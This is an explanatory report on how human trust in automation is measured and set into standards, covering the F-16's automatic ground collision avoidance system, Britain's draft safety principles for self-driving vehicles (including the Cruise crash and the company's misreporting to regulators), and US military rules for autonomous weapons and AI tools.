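In 1997 the engineers, now working with Sweden, ran flight tests to find out when a recovery would feel too early to pilots. Pilots flew at terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They also rated their anxiety at that moment, so the engineers could tell when someone had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

Earlier efforts had measured the danger by height above the ground. Height is a poor guide because an aircraft at 1,000 feet has ten seconds before impact if it is descending at 100 feet per second, but only one second if it is diving at 1,000 feet per second. The engineers instead measured the time left until the aircraft's hardest pull-up would only just clear the ground.

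Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was both "aggressive" and "timely". An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A sluggish aircraft has to start pulling up earlier than a nimble one, but this is already included in working out the last moment, so the same 1.5 seconds can apply to every type of aircraft. The engineers named this interval the nuisance budget. If *T* is the time left in seconds, a recovery has to begin while:

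0 ≤ *T* ≤ 1.5

If *T* is below zero, the aircraft hits the ground. If *T* is above 1.5, the pilot considers the recovery a nuisance activation, meaning an intervention that is unnecessary or too early.

The software can only estimate *T*, because its terrain map, sensors and prediction of the pull-up all contain errors. The 1.5 seconds therefore became the engineers' margin for error. If the estimate can be wrong by half a second in either direction, they can set the software to act when it estimates that half a second is left. The true figure will then be between zero and one second, which is acceptable. If the estimate can be wrong by a whole second, the software has to act when it estimates that one second is left. The true figure will then be between zero and two seconds, so some recoveries will begin too early, and the engineers will need a better map or better sensors.

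Pilots' discomfort had become a requirement that engineers could verify by timing each recovery. That requirement ruled out relying on a warning, because earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably. A useful warning would have to sound when *T* is 2 or more, which pilots consider too early. Only a system that acts without waiting for the pilot can meet the limit, so pilots' dislike of early interruptions became an argument for automatic control, even though they also disliked having the controls taken from them.

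Niedober and colleagues give the limit as a single figure, 1.5 seconds, and do not report how many pilots flew the tests or how much they differed. If that figure was the average, roughly half the pilots would have found a recovery at that point too early. However, the test pilots whom Koltai and colleagues later interviewed said that the system did not act sooner than they would have.

### The pull-up and the chevrons

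Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and checks that path against the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training. The pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers.

Two arrowheads, called chevrons, warn the pilot of an automatic pull-up on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot. They appear at the left and right edges when the software detects a possible collision, then move inwards and meet as the pull-up begins. A pilot who sees them closing can recover the aircraft before the system does. The chevrons appear earlier than the nuisance limit allows for an automatic recovery, but a pilot who knows where the ground is can ignore them.

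Test pilots who check whether a system works as designed generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test it for operational use wanted them on. Critics feared that pilots would use the chevrons to see how much closer they could fly to the ground.

### What the test pilots said

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 15 experimental test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California online, then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar pull-up.

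Koltai and colleagues, who reported on the same pilots, found that reputation affected pilots' trust before anyone had flown with the system. Pilots trusted it more because they thought its engineers were competent, and said they would more readily accept a recommendation of new technology from a fellow pilot than from a manager. False rumours reduced trust, including one that Auto-GCAS didn't work, which was based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it.

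Most of the pilots were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, and 80% chose the same level. This agreement may have helped the engineers design a system that pilots would accept, although both groups had worked with the system for some time before they were asked.

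Eleven pilots also marked on a graph how their trust had changed. At first, they trusted Auto-GCAS less than they thought its capability deserved. By the end, their trust nearly matched how capable they thought it was, but was still slightly lower. The researchers interpreted this as calibrated trust with some "healthy skepticism". But the pilots judged the system's capability themselves, so the graph shows only that their trust nearly matched their own opinion of the system, which may not have been accurate.

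These pilots are a poor guide to how others would react. They had a median of 2.5 years' experience with Auto-GCAS, and contacts in the Air Force and NASA helped recruit them. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that involving people from the programme may have made the results too positive. Several of the researchers also worked for the Air Force or NASA, which had helped develop the system.

### What operational pilots said

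A better test came when ordinary F-16 pilots started using the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and a large survey sent out in April 2015.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported the first year's interviews. Pilots generally liked the system, and the researchers judged their trust in it appropriate. Its reliable performance, including news of lives saved, built that trust. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which may have protected their opinion of the system as a whole. They also said that activations did not harm reputation, which the researchers had not expected. If this meant the reputation of the pilot who needed saving, the idea that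 crashes weed out the weak had weakened.

Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots from shortly after Auto-GCAS entered service. The model predicts that people will use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports that pilots' use of Auto-GCAS was strongly related to how useful they thought it was. Ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness. A single survey can't show whether pilots use the system because they find it useful, or come to find it useful because they have left it on and it hasn't bothered them.

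Joseph Lyons, who worked on several of these studies, gave a similar account. He told Giardina in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots "did not really like" the system at first but learned to appreciate that it could save their lives. He added that it did not interfere very often, which implies that it sometimes did. His team was looking for such cases so that the developers could correct them.

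### Aircraft and pilots saved

Engineers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of later use, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but they could not show how pilots would behave once they flew with the system every day.

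Air Force Magazine reported that Auto-GCAS saved two pilots within its first four months in service, including one who was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. Lockheed Martin later credited it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the same number of F-16s and adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Since the F-22 has one seat, the combined total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. Both counts are probably some years old, so the total may now be higher.

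Counting a "save" requires judging what would have happened without Auto-GCAS. This is easy when the pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground, but harder when the pilot is disoriented and might have recovered in time. Popular Science reported two cases in Nevada in which the system activated after pilots fainted, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credited Auto-GCAS with saving them, which seems reasonable because neither could have started the pull-up.

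### What the nuisance limit costs

Some crashes may happen because the system waits. If the map is wrong or the aircraft doesn't respond as predicted, a pull-up might succeed if it starts three seconds before the last moment but fail if it starts only one second before.

If the system prevents 98% of historical crashes with the limit in place, removing the limit could prevent at most the other 2%, and some of those crashes would probably happen anyway for unrelated reasons. By the earlier calculation, pilots would cancel the whole gain if they switched off a more intrusive system on just one dangerous flight in 50.

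But 98% is an estimate from past crashes, even though the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* presents it as what the system can do. Checking it would require counting both the saves and the ground collisions by aircraft that had Auto-GCAS switched on. If the figure is right, the expected number of such collisions alongside the 12 F-16 saves is about 0.24 (12 × 0.02/0.98). Two or three would suggest that the figure is too high, and investigators could then ask whether an earlier pull-up would have prevented them.

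### Do pilots take more risks?

The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how operational pilots fly, because fighter pilots look for any advantage and it is useful in combat to see exactly how much room is left above the ground.

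A modest increase in risk would not cancel the benefit. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into trouble 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. That is far more protection than the team had in the invented example where its supervisor relaxed. But the 98% figure is based on crashes by pilots who didn't have the system. Pilots who deliberately fly close to its limits will more often be in situations where a map error or a slow response is fatal, so the figure may not hold for them.

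Riskier flying would also make the record look better, because it gives the system more crashes to prevent. Shapiro cites an Air Force forecast that Auto-GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. Lockheed Martin's count of 13 pilots saved already exceeds the forecast for lives. The difference could easily be due to chance or a cautious forecast, but the number of saves alone can't rule out a change in how pilots fly. Koltai and colleagues proposed a more direct test that would have some pilots fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, then compare their altitudes.

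### Did design, training or the saves create the trust?

The test pilots were interviewed before the system entered service, so the saves can't explain their trust, but they had seen it work repeatedly in tests. They said the lack of false alarms mattered most, which supports the decision to design around the nuisance limit. But their trust also rose with experience of the system, and the interviews can't separate the effect of a good design from the effect of watching it work.

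Operational pilots had less direct experience. Only about 12% of the 142 surveyed had been through an activation, so most must have formed their opinion from training, other people's accounts, or many flights on which the system did nothing. Uneventful flights may be the best evidence that the nuisance limit works, but they can't show a pilot whether the system would pull up in time. Pilots could learn that from stories of saves, which reached the squadrons within months of the first installations.

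No study compared pilots who had the nuisance limit with pilots who had a more intrusive version. The closest comparison is with the older warning systems, which pilots turned off because of false alarms, but those systems also could not save an unconscious pilot. The Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers, the next aircraft to get Auto-GCAS, could provide better evidence. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in 2026 that the Navy would begin installing the system on them. Researchers could survey Navy pilots before installation, after training and after the first save in their own fleet, although many will already have heard about the F-16s.

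## How do public expectations become a legal safety standard?

Engineers measured F-16 pilots' dislike of early interventions in flight and turned it into a limit of 1.5 seconds. A country's expectations of self-driving cars are harder to measure, and a government has to write them into law before most people have ridden in one. Great Britain is a useful case because it has published most of the steps, from the first call for evidence to a draft standard.

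### What Parliament left open

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction, but both phrases are too vague for an engineer to build to.

Section 2, headed *Statement of safety principles*, requires the Transport Secretary to write principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with them than without them. The minister must also consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles.

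The phrase Parliament used, "careful and competent", is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on it as one of three possible standards for automated vehicles. The other two were being as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident, and being safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The last government chose "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to a later consultation supported and 39% opposed.

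MPs asked what the phrase would mean in practice. Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024) records a minister being asked whether a car could tell that a pedestrian was blind. He said it probably couldn't yet, and that such details would be worked out later through consultation with road users, safety groups and industry.

### Who replied to the call for evidence

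The government asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. The Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability groups or academic institutions responded. The call for evidence had 39 questions, many of them technical, so it was unlikely to attract the pedestrians who will cross the road in front of these cars.

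Some respondents thought that comparing the cars with human drivers, especially average ones, would set the standard too low, since the public expects far more of trains and aircraft. Others doubted that anyone could make the comparison before the cars had driven a very long way, and wanted regulators to check engineering quality first and compare crash rates later. Several objected to relying on safety cases written by the manufacturers. Industry respondents mostly wanted Britain to follow the international rules then being drafted at the United Nations.

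### What 84 people made of "careful and competent"

The department also paid for research with ordinary people. Two research consultancies, DG Cities and Reed Mobility, ran it with a market research firm and reported it in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Eighty-four people took part in six workshops, with one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester (a large city), Stirling (a small city) and Acle (a rural part of Norfolk). They discussed road casualty figures, questioned an expert, sorted cards describing incidents and kinds of evidence, and filled in surveys before and after.

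Before the workshops, 38% thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles, and afterwards 73% did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, and 11% still said no at the end.

The participants explained the phrase by describing behaviour. They said such a driver anticipates hazards, follows the rules, suits their speed to the conditions, behaves predictably and considers other people. Hardly anyone mentioned crash rates unprompted, perhaps partly because people don't know them. In an earlier survey, reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, and the average guess was less than half the true number.

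Most drivers believed that most people on the road already drive carefully and competently, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Rural drivers wanted a car that would cross road markings when it was safe to, interpret flashed headlights and avoid holding up traffic. No car can fully satisfy both them and the rural non-drivers, who wanted one that followed the Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users, very closely.

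There was more agreement about what they would not accept:

- A standard equal to the average driver. Most participants rejected this, and people accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it was higher.
- Companies that set the standard or certify themselves. Asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit. Sixteen chose real-world crash data, and 11 a comparison with a careful and competent human.
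- A phrase with no further definition. One driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means".
- A high standard at launch that companies let slip later.

The rise from 38% to 73% may partly reflect how the facilitators presented the standard. They showed participants a chart that placed "careful and competent" well above the average driver, as a "golden standard", and the researchers acknowledge that this may have won more support than the words alone would have. The researchers also concluded that the government should define the benchmark as the standard of only "the very best drivers". But British courts already apply the "careful and competent" test to ordinary motorists, who can be prosecuted for careless driving if they fall below it. Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers drag the average down, but most can't be the very best.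 So the participants may have endorsed a stricter standard than the one in the Act.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and not representative, so it is much better evidence of what people might want from the standard than of how many want it.

### What went into the draft

On 17 June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). A self-driving vehicle should:

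1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Stay under control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive itself only within the limits of its design.
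10. Take account of the particular territory where it operates.

The first five could almost have come from the workshops. The others come more from the law, the call for evidence and the features of the machines themselves. The promise of fairness to vulnerable road users predates the research, since PACTS (2024), a road safety charity that advises Parliament, had noted it in the papers published with the Bill.

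| What people asked for | What the draft does | The department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Sets the standard as equivalent to careful and competent drivers | This excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers |
| Better than careful and competent | Leaves it out | Nobody has defined it, and it could delay the cars and their benefits |
| No group made worse off | Principle 6: no "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group | Overall gains should not come at one group's expense |
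| A number, such as a percentage fewer crashes | Leaves it out | Too little data, and it would arrive too late |
| Cars whose decisions can be explained | Leaves it out | Other rules are a better place for it |
| Independent certification | Leaves it to the authorisation process | A separate consultation will cover the details |
| Checks after launch | Requires an annual report on the fleet's performance | The Act already demands one |

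The department's case against a numerical target is strong for now. Britain has roughly five road deaths for every billion vehicle miles. By the formula RAND used for American roads, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show it was no worse. The journalist Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, counted a couple of dozen cars on trial in London. Driving day and night at 25 mph, they would need more than a century to cover that distance. The department adds that crash records are unreliable in some police areas, so local comparisons would be unreliable too.

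The department's refusal to go above "careful and competent" is easier to dispute. Respondents who wanted a higher standard did describe much the same behaviour as those who didn't, but the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher and fairly clear standard, that of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Some workshop participants independently proposed the advanced driving test or the standard of an experienced instructor. The department's other reason, that Britain does not want to ask manufacturers for more than other countries do, probably matters more. The draft United Nations regulation, which should come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it, also uses "competent and careful".

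The draft also depends on the department's assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. That is plausible, but a machine that behaves well in every situation testers thought of can still fail in others. The annual report would show such a failure only after it had happened.

### After the consultation closed

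The consultation ended on 9 September 2026. In the announcement to Parliament, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister promised a final statement for approval in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026). The law firm CMS expects the whole Act to be working in the second half of that year.

Industry broadly likes the draft but disagrees about measurement. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a trade association for transport technology, called it a sensible foundation that still needed clear definitions and objective metrics. techUK, which represents technology companies, argued that no single metric would work for every vehicle in every setting, and that the statement's purpose should be to reassure the public. The department sees the main purpose as guiding the minister's decisions. That seems the safer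 choice, because a statement written mainly to reassure would be of little use for rejecting a vehicle.

Other critics think the draft covers too little. In a debate on driverless vehicles on 25 November, the minister, Justin Madders, confirmed to MPs that monitoring would continue once the cars were in use. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reported the Institute of the Motor Industry's objection that the draft requires no competence from the people who repair the cars and recalibrate their sensors. A car with a badly aligned camera is not careful and competent, so this looks like a real gap, even if other rules could fill it.

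In London, the dispute is also about who decides. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considered congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety from one another and taxi drivers' jobs alongside road danger. A safety principle cannot settle all of these concerns, because it cannot determine whether a city wants more cars. Wolmar welcomed the report's call for more local accountability, since central government sets the timetable for autonomous vehicles on the capital's streets.

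The public also reacted before the final version came out. Ten days after the consultation opened, a Waymo car collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in south London. O'Malley (2026) wrote in an essay that many people online took a photograph of the scene as proof that such cars should not be on British streets.

### From a principle to a test

Under principle 3, a vehicle should respond to hazards "proactively". Workshop participants discussed a child in the road, and some expected a good car to anticipate this and drive accordingly. In a hypothetical example, an engineer could turn that expectation into a requirement that, on a dry street lined with parked cars, the vehicle shall stop without touching a child-sized dummy that steps out 15 metres ahead.

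If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking, the distance needed to stop is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The stopping distances in the Highway Code imply a human reaction time of about 0.67 seconds and braking of about 6.5 metres per second squared. Suppose a self-driving car brakes equally hard but reacts in 0.2 seconds.

| | Distance to stop from 30 mph | Highest speed that allows a stop in 15 m |
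|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 23 m | 23 mph |
| Self-driving car | 16.5 m | 28 mph |

Even with its faster reactions, the car would hit the child at 30 mph, so it has to slow down before the child is visible. The word "proactively" adds this requirement to "quickly", and a tester can check it on a track. If the car stops in time on all 300 of 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail less than 1% of the time, provided that the runs are independent and resemble real streets.

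Several choices in this test are not engineering decisions, including the 15-metre distance and the acceptance of one failure in 100 such encounters. A child can also step out 5 metres ahead, but a car that could always stop in that distance would have to pass every parked van at about 15 mph. The drivers behind might then overtake dangerously, a risk that one respondent to the call for evidence raised.

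The hardest choice is whether a self-driving car should do 23 or 28 mph. At 28, it would be as safe as a careful human driving at 23, in the sense that both could just stop in time. But a parent on the pavement would see it pass a row of parked vehicles faster than a careful person would drive, and the workshop participants judged driving by how it looked. The draft combines a standard based on the level of safety with principles based on behaviour, and here they support different speeds. The government's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment for self-driving vehicles, initially for pilot schemes, and an examiner would probably prefer 23.

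### Three ways to decide what is acceptable

Regulators have three main ways to set an acceptance threshold, and each relies on a different idea of what the public has agreed to.

British law on workplace safety requires risks to be **as low as reasonably practicable**. Whoever creates a risk must reduce it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Suppose a better sensor would prevent ten serious injuries a year, and society values preventing each one at £250,000. If the sensor costs £3 million a year, that is more than the £2.5 million benefit but not grossly more, so the company would probably have to fit it. The company would not have to fit it if it cost £50 million a year. This approach assumes that people would accept whatever danger is left after a company has made a reasonable effort, though not that they have accepted the present level. They have no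 say in how much money counts as reasonable.

French railways developed the rule that a new system must be **at least as good as the existing one** overall. Applying the rule requires a safety record for the old system, but no monetary value for an injury. However, the rule equates tolerating a risk with consenting to it, as Starr did in 1969 when he inferred acceptable risk from death statistics. The non-drivers in Leicester live with the risk from human drivers because they have no alternative. A self-driving car that was only as safe as those drivers would preserve a danger that the non-drivers never agreed to.

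The third test is a **net reduction in harm**. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017, holding that self-driving systems are justified only if they reduce harm compared with human driving. This test can be stricter than the second. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, and the self-driving cars that replace them are 20% safer per mile but so cheap that people travel 50% further. Injuries would rise to 120 (100 × 0.8 × 1.5), even though each car is safer than the driver it replaced. A net reduction can also hide a shift in harm from one group to another. If passengers' injuries fall by 30 and pedestrians' rise by 10, the total falls by 20, but pedestrians face more risk without having been asked.

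The British Act combines the second and third tests. Its first aim compares the cars with good human drivers, and its second is for the roads to be safer than they would otherwise be. Principle 6 partly protects the pedestrians, and its requirement that cars seek to minimise risk is close to the first test. However, the word "disproportionate" allows some transfer of risk, with no numerical limit.

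### The Cruise crash and the missing seconds

A safety standard also depends on regulators knowing what happened in a crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

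The human driver was largely responsible for the first impact, and the automated car for the dragging. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which was published in January 2024 with a technical study by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car mistook the impact for a collision with its side and then moved to clear the lane, as it was programmed to do. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over after a minor bump is careful and competent behaviour, so the manoeuvre that injured her could have passed a test of ordinary good driving. Cruise recalled 950 cars about five weeks after the crash to change the software.

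The other failure took place in Cruise's meetings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In its suspension order of 24 October, the department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the vehicle's first stop. Officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording ten days after the first meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video at that meeting.

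Quinn Emanuel's account lies between the two. Cruise's staff had meant to inform regulators by playing them the whole recording, but poor internet connections probably stopped some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. Since Cruise paid for the report, readers may reasonably trust its criticisms of the company more than its excuses.

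The department said it suspended the driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The later penalties were mainly for the misrepresentation. Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month. It cited the cost and growing competition, so the scandal was probably not the only cause, but the software fault itself had taken only weeks to correct.

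The case supports the workshop participants who refused to rely on what manufacturers told them. The British Act protects the standard in a way that none of the ten principles can, by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about a self-driving vehicle.

### Rules that put a person in the team

Some rules address public concern by requiring a person in the vehicle or in remote contact with it. New York City's first permit for Waymo, in August 2025, covered up to eight test cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel. California lets companies test cars without a driver inside, but requires a remote operator who can communicate with the passengers. In 2023, its legislature voted to require a trained person in every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and a similar one in 2024. The Teamsters,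 a union that represents truck drivers, had campaigned for both bills, so the concern was about jobs as well as crashes.

Federal aviation rules require American airlines to have at least two pilots in the cockpit, however capable the autopilot. Under the standard rules for small commercial drones, one person may fly only one drone at a time and normally has to keep it in sight, unless the regulator grants an exception.

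A rule that requires a human in the vehicle is easy for the public to understand and for an inspector to check, but it can satisfy people without making them safer. In 2018, the trained operator behind the wheel of Uber's test car in Arizona was watching a television show. A rule that only requires a person to be present does not address how long they can stay alert or how the machine should help them.

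Britain has taken nearly the opposite approach. A vehicle counts as autonomous under the Act only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a manufacturer can't get a car authorised by promising that someone will watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* explains that a vehicle with no "user-in-charge" aboard must still have a responsible operator. If there is a user-in-charge, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This immunity also keeps legal blame from falling on the nearest human, whom participants in the blame studies tended to blame.

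The user may still have to take over when the car signals them to, but the ten principles do not cover this handover. The department has left it to other regulations because it drafted the statement to judge the vehicle. A car could therefore satisfy all ten principles and still return control to a user who has just woken up.

Requiring a safety case is more flexible than requiring a person, because a company could keep the human if it can show that the human helps, or remove them if it can show that the car is safe alone. The draft United Nations regulation would make manufacturers submit a safety case, along with evidence of how they manage safety, and California proposed a similar requirement in 2025. The public would have to trust whoever reviews the safety case, and 35 of the 84 people in the British workshops had already said they wanted a reviewer independent of the company.

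## How do armed forces decide whether a machine teammate can be trusted?

In the US military, the department that orders a machine also tests it, approves it and sends people into combat with it. But several groups have to be convinced in the process, and they mean different things by trust.

### Who has to be convinced

Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, described three groups that could end up defining "trustworthy AI" for the Pentagon. Plummer is a former Army officer and defence official who now works for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Each group's definition would lead to different spending:

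| Who decides | What "trustworthy" means | Where the money goes | Likely result, in Plummer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and programme managers | Technically assured, for example against tampering | Laboratory tests, verification and validation | Secure but brittle systems, or ones that never fully reach the field |
| Operators | Reliable, easy to use and robust in battle | Interfaces, repeated field trials, data for missions | Systems that people use, though current purchasing rules make this the hardest to achieve |
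| Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers | Explainable, with a human in the loop | Ways to show who was responsible | Few units adopt the systems |

One machine could satisfy all three groups, but the groups compete for the same time and money. Suppose a squadron wants new software in its drones after every exercise. The engineers want a month to test each version, and the lawyers want the drone to get permission by radio before it acts, even though the enemy may be jamming the signal. Plummer thinks that in such conflicts, whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review usually wins.

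Plummer wants the operators' definition to come first. Under this proposal, Congress would require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system went into production, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would resolve conflicts between the definitions. The assessment would ask whether the system works over poor communications links, reduces mental effort, connects to other systems without an engineer's help and fails gracefully.

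Those are sensible questions, and most of them are about whether the machine is trustworthy. But Plummer would also let programmes advance based on "demonstrated operator confidence", which is riskier. The Patriot operators who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were confident in their system. A safer assessment would compare operators' confidence in each case with how well the machine performed.

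Plummer's list leaves out commanders, who answer for what their units do, including what a machine does under their orders. According to CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the Naval Postgraduate School's robotics consortium, commanders who remain responsible will avoid even advanced machines that they don't trust. A pilot may be satisfied that a drone flies well, but the commander also needs to know who is to blame if the pilot and drone make a mistake together.

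The public has no vote on a particular drone either, but it can act through Congress. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports a letter in which three senior Democrats warned that AI errors could weaken trust in American intelligence among the public and allies. The letter also accused the Pentagon of harassing an AI company that was reluctant to let the military use its products in fully autonomous attacks. A supplier may therefore judge a machine unfit for a use that the military considers safe enough, and refuse to allow it.

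### What the rules require

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix that level or require a person to approve every shot.

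Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that protect a ship or base from a sudden missile attack. For the human and machine together, the directive asks for evidence that:

- the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it;
- it finishes an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise stops or asks for further input;
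- trained operators can readily understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off;
- training and procedures teach operators and commanders what its autonomy can and cannot do.

These requirements would rule out a weapon that confuses its operators. But they don't specify how often an operator must catch the machine's mistakes, or require a test of whether operators' trust is calibrated. A programme could meet the requirements with a clear display and a good training course, even if its operators stopped paying attention after a month.

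Operational tests could reveal that problem, because US law defines them as field tests under realistic combat conditions by typical military users. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued Manual 5000.101 on such tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The research and engineering office published a guidebook in February 2025 on developmental tests, which come earlier. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff by about half.

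The directive's definitions were still in place in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive was therefore probably still in force at the end of the year, though much of the policy around it had changed. According to the senators, the administration had revoked National Security Memorandum 25, the previous government's policy on AI in national security. Hegseth had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" military in January 2026.

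Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had created a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI has grown much more slowly. Congressional auditors found that it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Rules for military AI will have little effect without enough people to check that programmes follow them.

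The directive also covers only weapons. A chatbot that tells an analyst what a ship is carrying falls outside it, even if the answer leads to an armed boarding. Such tools can arrive quickly. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. If 100 testers each checked 20 answers a day for four days and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1 in 2,700. But they would know very little about how analysts would treat the model after getting used to it. Google may have given the department access before the release, in which case testers had longer.

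### What the safety standard leaves out

Under a standard called MIL-STD-882E, engineers list the possible hazards of military equipment and rate each one by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Since the chance of a software failure is hard to estimate, they also consider how much control the software has. Software that acts alone needs the most rigorous checking, while software that only informs a person's decision generally needs less.

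This makes sense if the person actually decides. If the person accepts whatever appears on the screen, the software has nearly as much control as an autonomous system, but engineers have checked it less thoroughly. People applying the standard can't tell from the design whether this will happen, since the same program may advise one user and effectively decide for another.

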